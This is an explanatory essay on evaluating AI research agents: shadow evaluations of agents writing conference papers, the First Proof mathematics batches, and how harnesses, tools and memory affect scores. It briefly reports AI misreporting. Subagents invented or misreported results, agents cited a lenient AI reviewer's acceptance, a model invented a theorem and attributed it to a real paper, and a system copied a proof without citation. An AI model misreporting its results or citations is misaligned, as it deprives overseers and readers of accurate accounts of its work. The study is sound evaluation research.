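Kirgis and colleagues wanted to keep the open-ended question but replace hurried reviewers with people who knew the subject thoroughly. They worked with the researchers behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. These researchers took one central question from each paper, worded it without hinting at a promising approach, and helped set a budget large enough to answer it.

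The first paper, which the study calls Personas, is about stable patterns of behaviour in language models. The agent had to find out whether researchers can separate, measure and control these patterns by adjusting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It also had to test whether the adjustments affected some behaviour it had not directly trained.

The second paper is about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy can fall without warning when the data change. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed harmlessly, without using the correct answers for the new data. The method also had to exploit something specific to these models.

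Each run used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from several companies. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional credits for computing hardware, and access to the open web. It could assign parts of the work to subagents, which are separate model sessions. One subagent acted as an internal checker and saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

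People intervened three times. They repaired a fault in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by one day, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers to be easier to read. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
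| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no signal could work.

The agents did better at the practical work. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired most of the technical faults they met. In the TabPFN run, for instance, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the problem. Before seeing any results, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Both reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The Personas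 agent found that a model could pick up the style of a misaligned model without behaving badly in other ways, which Africa considered significant.

### What went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five failure modes. The first was poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable claim needs. The Personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. After five hours, it had some positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. Both agents relied heavily on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The TabPFN agent used data with naturally occurring changes only in a final set of experiments, to corroborate conclusions it had already reached.

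The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. It pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, including that the TabPFN agent had drawn a general conclusion from six failed statistics. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment, partly because the reviews listed serious and trivial faults together and the agents gave them similar weight. One of the outside tools was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

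Neither agent backtracked effectively. The TabPFN agent refuted all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper claiming that no method of the required kind could work. It could have given the question to a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but the agents rarely used subagents this way. The test's design may have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and a negative result was one of the few ways to finish.

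The agents also managed their resources badly. The Personas agent used just over a third of its model credits, and the TabPFN agent used about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agents could check the time and their spending at any time, and according to the logs they often did. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing how long work takes, and so underestimate how much an agent can do in a few hours.

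The last failure mode was instruction drift, in which the agents gradually stopped following instructions. They had a limit of nine pages, but both papers ran onto a tenth, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had one paid credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but only one used it. Kirgis and colleagues link the drift to information lost in compaction.

These categories are less firmly established than the behaviour they describe. Settling on an approach too early could account for much of the first three, and the study's collaborators disagree about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an idea. The answer matters because better instructions might fix one problem and not another. After pilot runs in which the agents explored too little, the team instructed them to explore for a minimum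 period, but they still ended exploration early.

Dishonesty was not among the failure modes, although seven of eleven collaborators had expected selective reporting of results. The agents abandoned attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

### A second model and harness

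To find out whether OpenClaw was responsible, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The time limit and the budget for model credits stayed the same. If the agent stopped early, the harness had another copy of the model review the paper, gave the review to the agent and restarted the work.

This solved the problem of unspent money, but the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money moving between hypotheses, so it had little left for testing the best one on a larger scale or for writing. The final draft had badly formatted figures, no appendices and, in the team's view, no new contribution. However, the agent did find and use a data set with real changes in it, an improvement on the first agent, which had worked almost entirely with artificial ones.

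The repeat makes it less likely that the failure was specific to OpenClaw or Opus 4.8. But it covered only one of the two questions, and Kirgis and colleagues report no scores for it from the original authors, so its result depends more on the team's own judgment. The model and the harness also changed together, so the repeat can't show what either contributed.

### Objections to the shadow evaluations

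Two papers are a very small sample. A system that succeeds half the time would fail on both in one case out of four. Kirgis and colleagues accept this limitation but reply that the same failure modes appeared in all five of their runs, including the two pilots. The logs add evidence that the scores lack, because an agent that abandons its plan five hours into a six-day project has shown a weakness whether or not its paper would have passed. But neither the logs nor the scores can show how common that weakness is on other questions. The team chose two papers that called for original ideas, and agents might do better on research that extends existing work in small steps.

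The graders were not blind, had spent months on their own answers, and were coauthors of the study. There is some evidence that this affected how they saw the work. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, but an answer can miss that point and still answer the question well.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have published the expert reviews so that others can judge. Several of the criticisms don't depend on taste. Anyone can count the pages, or confirm that the TabPFN agent rewrote an existing method whose code was publicly available. The AI reviewers, which had no approach of their own to defend, found many of the same faults. But when put in the reviewing subagent's position, they rejected every draft they saw, and Kirgis and colleagues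 acknowledge that such a reviewer might reject everything. A stronger test would mix in papers by people who had not seen the original answer and grade them the same way, to show what score a competent outsider would receive after six days.

The harness might also have held the model back. The fault in OpenClaw forced the team to reset the session fourteen times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working history each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the papers were of similar quality despite the difference in resets. That is weak evidence, since there was only one run per question and the run with more resets received the lower score. The repeat in Codex and an earlier experiment are better evidence that the harness did not hold the model back. In the earlier experiment, a similar setup with the older Claude Opus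 4.6 built and released a phone app by itself, so OpenClaw can evidently support a long engineering project.

Neither reply rules out that a better harness would help. When twelve collaborators were asked beforehand whether a stronger harness could fix a failure, three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. After the pilots, the team had Claude Fable 5 revise the harness, but the model made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not solve the main problems. A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's summary of the study on AI as Normal Technology, commented that planning, budgeting and deciding when work is good enough may all depend on the harness as much as on the model. The study therefore supports a stronger conclusion about the two systems than about the models inside them.

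The agents in OpenClaw may also have needed more time, but it would probably have helped only if they had used it to start again. The original authors had spent months on their papers, but the agents had to answer only one question from each paper and left most of their credits unused. The reviewers complained about the choice of data and the reasoning, not about the number of experiments. More reasoning within each model call did help. The pilots, which ran without it, produced shallower literature reviews and much worse writing.

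Some of the evaluators' core team are known for arguing that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and such a study involves many choices that could favour that view. The evaluators disclosed this, recruited collaborators who disagreed and recorded predictions in advance. In their summary, they also invite "adversarial collaborators" to join the core team for future studies, which would be a more effective safeguard than disclosure.

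Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but apparently had not published those results by early October 2026. Neither of their two systems used the models that lead the more recent tests described earlier, such as GPT-6 Astra. Other groups could run the method on those models, since it requires only a new unpublished paper and willing authors.

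Concurrent work by Ahmed and colleagues (2026) uses a similar method in the natural sciences. Specialised AI systems write complete research papers, and experts in the field compare them with an original study. The two main differences, according to Kirgis and colleagues, are that the original studies are already public and that the graders did not write them. Graders without an answer of their own are less likely to favour one approach, but a system might have seen a published study in training or find it online. An evaluator could avoid both problems by taking the question from an unpublished paper and asking independent experts to grade the answers, though those experts would need time to learn what the paper's authors already know.

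## How much of a result comes from the model, and how much from its harness and tools?

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their shadow evaluations, they changed the model and the harness together, so nobody could tell which was responsible for the differences. An evaluator who wants to separate the two can use one of three designs:

- Hold the harness fixed and change the model. Every model gets the same prompts, tools and limits.
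- Hold the model fixed and change the harness. An ablation of one part of the harness is a small version of this.
- Do both in a grid, running every model in every harness.

*h1* (2026), named after a harness for writing proofs in Lean, has examples of the first two. One experiment compares h1 with two other agents on problems posed by Erdős, using Gemini 3.1 Pro in all three. Another keeps h1 and its instructions the same and gives six problems to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a limit of $300 per attempt. The models made between nine and sixteen attempts at each problem, enough to estimate a rough success rate.

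Grids often have gaps because running every combination is expensive. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on unproved conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Some models ran in three versions of the agent, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran only in the basic one, so a fair comparison that includes them has to use the basic version for every model. In that version, with $200 per conjecture, scores on 100 conjectures ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5.

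### When the effects do not add up

A grid can reveal an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one part depends on another. Write S(m, h) for the success rate of model m in harness h. With models 1 and 2 and harnesses A and B, the interaction is the difference between what harness B adds to each model:

I = [S(2, B) − S(2, A)] − [S(1, B) − S(1, A)]

If I is zero, switching from A to B adds the same number of points to both models. Here is an imaginary case in which it does not:

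| | Simple harness | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 20% |
| Stronger model | 40% | 80% |

The elaborate harness adds 10 points to the weaker model and 40 to the stronger one, so the interaction is 30 points. If a team moves from the weaker model in the simple harness to the stronger model in the elaborate one, it gains 70 points. If the team changes the model first, the model appears to add 30 points and the harness 40. If it changes the harness first, the harness appears to add 10 points and the model 60. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single figure for the model's share of the gain in this example.

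The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the same table, the elaborate harness doubles both models' success rates, so its effect as a ratio is the same for both. An interaction can also be negative if the harness helps the weaker model more.

### First Proof's second batch

The best-documented comparison of a model with and without a harness on research problems is in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test run that June. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They first tried their problems on several public models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None solved any of the final ten. The organisers left GPT-5.5 Pro out of this screening because they could not get it on terms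 that prevented OpenAI from keeping the data.

The organisers then ran four systems themselves, each consisting of code that called publicly available models. They loaded each system's code and the ten problems onto a freshly rented computer and gave the system 24 hours, with no human interaction and no token limit. The systems produced 39 solutions, which 30 expert referees graded without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection. The editors then decided on one verdict for each solution.

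The first two ratings count as a pass. Where a proof contained an error or gap, "minor revisions" meant that the referee trusted a mathematician in the field to repair it without a second review. The editors' verdicts give these totals:

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
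| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 1 | about $1,014 |

Three of the systems share a main model, so comparing them comes close to holding the model fixed. The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as the plain model, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed problems 3 and 5, which the plain model failed. Its solution to problem 5, on random differential equations, was essentially flawless and used a different approach from the human proof. Momus's low score can't be attributed to either its model or its harness, because both were different and its team found signs that timeouts had corrupted at least four calls.

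ProofCouncil, the winning harness (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), uses one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro as an author, which writes and revises the proof, and another as a critic, which looks for gaps. The author can send a question to a "council" of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and a further copy of GPT-5.5 Pro, or ask a coding agent to do a computation. The harness clears the critic's memory every three rounds, and a proof counts as accepted only when a critic with no memory of the discussion approves it. If that never happens, the run continues until it reaches a limit on rounds, cost or time, and ProofCouncil can still submit an unaccepted draft.

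The comparison between ProofCouncil and the plain model didn't hold the model fixed, because the council included Claude and Gemini as well as GPT-5.5 Pro. According to Schmitt and colleagues, Claude and Gemini made useful suggestions on problems 3 and 5, the two on which ProofCouncil and the plain model differed, and Claude suggested a correct direction on problem 3. GPT-5.5 Pro's own council answers also helped on both problems. An ablation that replaced the outside models with more copies of GPT-5.5 Pro could show how much they mattered.

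The logs offer some evidence of which parts are worth such a test. On problem 10, where the final proof had serious gaps, the critic that remembered earlier rounds accepted seven different drafts and the fresh critic rejected every one. On problem 8 a critic accepted a proof that the referees later rejected, and on problem 3 the critic rejected every version of a proof that the referees passed. An evaluator who removed the parts one at a time could still underrate them, because when two checks catch the same mistake, removing only one of them changes nothing.

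### Six problems or seven?

Published scores for the second batch disagree. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil "six or seven" and GPT-5.5 Pro four to five, and attributes the ranges to answers near the border of a pass. Schmitt and colleagues give ProofCouncil six and the plain model four out of nine. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that both systems had improved by two problems, to nine and seven, which implies scores of seven and five in June.

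Most of the disagreement concerns problem 6. The plain model solved it, but ProofCouncil submitted nothing because OpenAI's service kept returning errors and the harness did not recover. Schmitt and colleagues therefore leave problem 6 out for both systems, which reduces the plain model from five passes to four. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have earned the top rating on problem 6, which would bring its total to seven. October's figure probably comes from this, although the organisers do not explain it.

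The right count depends on the claim. ProofCouncil produced no proof of problem 6 that day, so its score is six out of ten for a claim about the whole system's reliability. A fairer test of whether the harness improves the model's mathematics drops problem 6 for both, which gives six for ProofCouncil and four for the plain model. Comparing six with five treats the systems unequally, because the plain model's solution to problem 6 came from a separate retry.

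### The third batch

First Proof ran its third batch in October 2026 under much the same rules. There were ten unpublished problems, now with proofs of up to twelve pages, and each system again had 24 hours and no human input. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately, with negative marks to discourage wrong answers. The main results were:

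| System | Models | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and three others | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

The other two entrants were Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, and MerLean, an academic harness that calls GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the five scores as 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0, which leaves 4 and 3 for these two. MerLean therefore solved at most four problems, while Astra alone solved seven. A harness can evidently make a result worse, although some of MerLean's work went to Sol instead of Astra.

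It is tempting to put the two batches together as a grid:

| | Alone | In ProofCouncil |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, June | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, October | 7 | 9 |

The interaction would be (9 − 7) − (6 − 5) = 1, which would suggest that the harness helped the stronger model more. If June's harness score were seven instead of six, the interaction would be zero, so the result depends on one service failure. The table also doesn't isolate the effects of the model and the harness, because the problems differed, ProofCouncil's supporting models changed, and October's harness could call Astra Pro while the plain entry used ordinary Astra. Even within one batch, with ten problems and one run each, scores could vary considerably by chance.

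Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, also warn against pooling the batches and note that First Proof's cost figures don't isolate the effect of a harness. They would evaluate a specific version of the whole workflow, including its tools, resources and human interventions.

### What the extra money bought

In the third batch, ProofCouncil spent $1,888 on nine solved problems, or about $210 each. Astra alone spent $36 on seven, or about $5 each. The average hides the price of the improvement, which is the extra spending divided by the extra problems:

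(1,888 − 36) / (9 − 7) = $926 per additional problem

A mathematician who has been stuck on a problem for months might gladly pay $926, but someone with a thousand small questions would use the model on its own.

ProofCouncil's costs varied widely between problems. In the second batch, the four problems with complete records that both it and the plain model solved (1, 2, 7 and 9) cost it $215 in total. The two that only ProofCouncil solved cost $1,025. The three on which it submitted unsuccessful proofs cost $1,945, about 61% of the total, including $951 for problem 4 alone. A harness that stopped unsuccessful attempts sooner would be far more economical, even if it solved no additional problems.

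The two extra problems in October don't yet show that ProofCouncil's design is good. For the price of one ProofCouncil run, someone could run Astra alone about 52 times. Suppose a single run solves a particular problem with probability q, and that the runs are independent. The probability that at least one of 52 runs solves it is 1 − (1 − q)⁵²:

| Chance of success in one run | Chance of at least one success in 52 runs |
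|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 5% | 93% |

We can't tell from a single failed run whether Astra is unable to solve a problem or would solve it once in twenty tries.

An *equal-spending baseline* addresses this by giving the plain model the same total budget as the harness. Before First Proof, *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) had already argued for comparing agents with simple baselines at the same cost. The gain would be due to the extra spending if 52 plain runs also solved nine problems, and to the division of work between author, critic and council if they still solved seven.

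For written proofs, such a baseline also needs a way to choose among 52 drafts, because First Proof accepts only one solution per problem. If an expert chooses, the baseline has received human help and many hours of unpaid reading. A fresh copy of Astra could choose instead, but its mistakes would count against the baseline and its cost would come out of the $1,888. The baseline should also be free to stop early on easy problems and spend the money on hard ones, as ProofCouncil does.

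First Proof attributes the improvement over a single query to "leveraging more compute", which is more cautious than crediting the design. But the UCLA harness in June shows that more compute isn't enough, since $4,799 bought no more passes than $117. How ProofCouncil uses its budget probably matters. The UCLA comparison isn't an equal-spending baseline either, because repeated plain runs might have made better use of the same money.

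Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had built the UCLA harness, later ran their own comparison on the second batch. A plain system passed four problems, Codex six, a harness called Danus seven, and their new harness, Ansatz, all ten. AI models judged the results, one of Ansatz's ten was a partial result, and some searches continued beyond their original runs. Ansatz's passes include problem 4, on which First Proof's referees had rejected every submission. Ansatz's ten can't be compared with ProofCouncil's six because the referees and spending limits were different.

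Budgets that are meant to be equal can still differ in practice. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed every model in FrontierMath Erdős $300 and 72 hours per problem, but OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so their harness calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra actually cost about twice as much, and the attempts that reached the limit had spent $545 to $572. Astra disproved one conjecture at a cost of $405, which was over the limit, so the result didn't count towards its official score. Failed attempts needed no correction, because they would also have failed with less money.

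Prices also fall, and at different rates for different systems. Between the batches, the cost of a ProofCouncil run dropped by 41% and that of a plain run by 69%, so one ProofCouncil run went from costing as much as 27 plain runs to costing as much as 52. Reporting tokens and elapsed time as well as dollars helps later readers recalculate the comparison.

### Formal proofs and a very simple agent

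Choosing among drafts is much easier when software can check a proof. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, built four agents at Google DeepMind that write proofs in Lean. All four use Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the proofs, and they form a small grid of harness features:

| | Without AlphaProof | With AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
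| Independent attempts | Basic agent | Basic agent plus AlphaProof |
| Evolutionary search | Evolutionary agent | Full agent |

In the basic agent, several copies of the model work separately. Each edits a draft, has Lean check it, reads the error messages and tries again. If the proof still has gaps when a round ends, the copy adds lessons from that round to the draft, which becomes the starting point for the next. AlphaProof is a separate system that the model can call to fill a gap. It was trained to prove olympiad-level statements in Lean. Evolutionary search keeps a shared collection of drafts. Cheaper models rank them by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the search uses the ranking to choose which drafts to develop further.

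The full agent worked on 353 open Erdős problems that other people had already translated into Lean, and solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested all four agents on those nine. The basic agent solved every one, though at higher cost on the harder ones, so the full agent's extra features weren't necessary to find these nine proofs.

The comparison covers only problems that the full agent solved. The basic agent never tried the 344 that the full agent failed, and it might have solved some of them. The published costs also leave out the cost of running AlphaProof, as *h1* points out. Both omissions favour the full agent, so the basic agent may be more competitive than the figures suggest.

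The "few hundred dollars" per solved problem excludes failed attempts, while First Proof's totals include them. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300, for example, the whole project would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem. A mathematician deciding whether to try the agent on one new problem needs to know both the cost of an attempt and the chance of success, which was nine in 353.

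According to The Decoder, the researchers credit the basic agent's success to better language models and to the way Lean's feedback keeps a model's reasoning on track. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tests neither, because all four agents used Lean and the same model for writing proofs. To measure the value of the feedback, an evaluator would need an agent that writes complete proofs without seeing error messages, with Lean checking only the final versions. Running the basic agent with an older model would measure the value of a better one.

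A later result seems to support the researchers' view that better models reduce the need for elaborate agents, although the harness and the standard for counting a success changed along with the models. The full agent had also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the integer-sequence encyclopedia, or 9%. On the same set, with a limit of $50 per conjecture, *OEIS Open* reports 30% for Claude Opus 4.8, 26% for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, at a similar cost. The 44 proofs passed a manual check for faithful translation and novelty, while *OEIS Open* counts any proof or disproof that passes verification. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro in the newer agent would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

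### Tools belong to the tested system

A model that can run code may find a counterexample in seconds that it would never find by reasoning alone. In ProofCouncil's run on the second batch, the coding agent refuted several intermediate claims before the author could build on them. It helped most when there was a definite claim to check and less when the author needed a new strategy. Removing it would probably hurt results on some problems and make no difference on others, and a single average would hide this variation.

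Tools can also fail. In *h1*, all sixteen attempts at Erdős problem 125 ended in timeouts from the program that runs Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues' basic agent had solved the same problem with the same model. The timeouts should count as failures in a claim about h1 as a system, but they don't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro can find the proof. An evaluator should report tool errors separately, so that readers can either count them as failures or exclude them.

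Access to the web raises a different problem, because a system can find an answer instead of deriving it. Unpublished problems reduce this risk but don't remove it. First Proof dropped one candidate for the second batch after a model's search found a reference from which the result followed quickly. A system may also find the method online when the answer isn't there. Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved a long-standing conjecture about paper Möbius bands, wrote Problem 2 as a variant that his published theorem would not settle directly. All three systems that solved it adapted his earlier proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line, including the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it.

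Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his solution could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. So the passes on problem 2 show that the systems could recognise a relevant proof and translate it to a new setting. That is a valuable research skill, but it is poor evidence that the systems could have found the idea themselves. It is also unclear whether the proof came from the web or from the model's training data. Running the same system without web access, and logging every page it opens when it has access, would help separate these sources.

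Web access also helps with checking. On problem 4, plain GPT-5.5 Pro invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper. A system that opened the paper would have found no such theorem. ProofCouncil made partial progress on the same problem and said clearly that it had no complete proof. But web access doesn't guarantee good citations. On problem 8, ProofCouncil's central step relied on two sources, one that covered only a special case and one that was irrelevant.

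In the third batch, the referees found adequate citations in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and in four of Astra's. The harness therefore improved attribution by three solutions and correctness by two, and an evaluator who scored only correctness would have missed the larger gain. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues note that web search was on for three of the five systems. This difference in web access could also affect both scores.

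A proof checker such as Lean gives stronger feedback than code or a search engine, because it can confirm that a proof is complete. Tsoukalas and colleagues found two recurring flaws in failed drafts that would be troublesome in ordinary prose. The agent often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the problem, and it sometimes justified a lemma by citing a result that did not exist. Lean rejected these drafts as incomplete. But Lean only checks the formal statement it receives. For two of the Erdős problems, the agent first proved a version that used the wrong notion of density, and people had to correct the statement.

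### One common harness or each developer's best?

Evaluators disagree about which harness to use when they compare models. If every model runs in the same harness, as in *Claw-Eval*, a company can't raise its score by assigning more engineers to the test. If the evaluator publishes the harness code, anyone can also inspect it.

First Proof's third batch tested Kimi K3 only in the Humanize harness, and used no other model in Humanize. Every solution from this pairing contained major errors, and the organisers concluded that open-weight systems are far behind closed ones. The result is clear for the systems tested, but the failure could come from the model, the harness or a poor fit between them. The model is a likely cause, because Astra solved seven problems without any added harness. However, MerLean's score shows that a harness can hold a capable model back. The most direct check would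 be to run Kimi K3 alone or inside ProofCouncil.

Supporters of developers' own harnesses reply that a common harness is not neutral, because a developer may train a model to work with particular tools or a particular way of storing its reasoning. A harness without them tests the model under conditions its users never meet. The choice of harness can change scores greatly. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which systems explore unfamiliar games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

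The objection to using each developer's best harness is that the score then partly reflects engineering and spending that the test may not record. ProofCouncil's team prepared for First Proof by running their system on 33 other problems, at about $213 each, and used the feedback to improve it. This preparation cost roughly $7,000, more than twice as much as the official run in June. Preparing on other problems is legitimate, but a team that couldn't afford it would enter the same model with a weaker harness.

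Evaluators can't always remove the harness, either. Scientific American describes GPT-5.5 Pro as several models combined in an "opaque, unified framework". If so, the entry that looks like a plain model already contains a harness that evaluators outside OpenAI can't remove. In that case, First Proof's comparison measures what an academic harness adds to a commercial one.

The right choice of harness depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator who wants to show that one model is better than another needs to run both in the same harness, and preferably in several. If the claim is that a product can do a certain kind of research, it makes sense to use the developer's own harness and report the full cost. Evaluators should avoid comparing one model in its best harness with another in a common one. If they can afford it, they can publish every model's score in both the common harness and the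 developer's own, as ARC Prize did for Astra. A large gap between the two scores means that the model's score depends heavily on the software around it.

First Proof takes a middle course. Teams bring their own harnesses, but the organisers run them under the same time limit and publish the code, logs and costs. They do not equalise spending. Among the October systems whose costs they announced, it ranged from $36 to about $2,000. Because the harnesses are public, other researchers could run the missing combinations of model and harness. Running each of three models in each of three harnesses five times would cost about $85,000 at ProofCouncil's October price and produce 450 proofs. Finding people to read them would be harder, since First Proof needed thirty experts for the 39 solutions in its second batch.

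## How should an evaluation treat memory?

The harness supplies any memory a research system has, so comparing harnesses partly means comparing their memory. Systems store material in five main ways, which differ in how long the material lasts.

| Kind of memory | How long it lasts | What it lets a system do | How it can distort a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in view | Until the context window fills up | Use earlier messages and results word for word | A larger window can look like better reasoning |
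| Compacted history | Until the next compaction | Keep working after the window fills up | A lost detail can look like a mistake in reasoning |
| Notes kept through a run | Until the run ends | Keep plans, rules and failed approaches | The score partly measures skill at taking notes |
| Records kept between runs | Until someone deletes them | Reuse lessons and code from earlier tasks | Each result depends on earlier tasks, and the records may contain answers |
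| Archive shared by several agents | As long as the archive exists | Build on other agents' work | One agent's error or leaked answer can reach all the others |

Compaction is risky in long projects because the summary has to leave things out before anyone can tell what will matter. In the imagined run about graphs, the summary left out the word "connected" and the next proof failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that announced the model, gives similar examples from programming, where a compaction can lose why a fix failed. OpenAI therefore added an experimental setting to Codex that lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes lack. The company planned to make this the default within weeks, so "Astra in Codex" may refer to two systems with different memories, depending on the date of the test.

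Stored records can also raise a score without improving the research. *NanoResearch* (2026) shows a note from a research agent's memory, with a warning that reviewers will ask whether a proposed component really causes the gain and advice to test versions without the component. This is good scientific advice, but a system with many notes about reviewers' habits could get better reviews for equally good ideas. Evaluators should therefore read what a system has stored before they test it.

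### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much memory can affect a current model's performance. Its environments are turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and goal by acting. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long histories. The table gives the score and the total cost, rounded to the nearest $100, at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

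| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

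The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are Astra's best scores in each harness, and they come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 points at low effort.

Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but very little in the other harness, where every score was between 96.7% and 99.9%. The effect of effort therefore depended on memory, although scores so close to 100% also leave little room for effort to help.

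A plausible explanation is that the Standard harness made Astra work out parts of each game repeatedly. Astra kept very compact notes, such as a single short line recording the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. It lost any reasoning it had not written down, and extra effort may have helped it reconstruct what was missing. Consistent with this explanation, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort. However, the explanation does not predict that Astra would score twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort, which it did.

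The comparison also can't show which feature was responsible. OpenAI says its harness changed two settings, preserved reasoning and compaction, to match real-world use more closely. Testing each setting without the other would separate their effects.

ARC Prize reports scores from two harnesses. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

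Omitting the label can mislead readers. OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% for Astra beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its footnote about the changed harness mentions only Astra. If the other two models ran in the Standard harness, the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but this result also comes from the Provider Adapter harness.

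ARC Prize notes that these puzzle games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Memory could have a larger or smaller effect in research, where a project may need a detail in its fifth month that seemed worthless in its first. An evaluator can still apply the method to research by giving the same model the same tasks with two kinds of memory and labeling each score with the kind used.

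### Taking memory away from research systems

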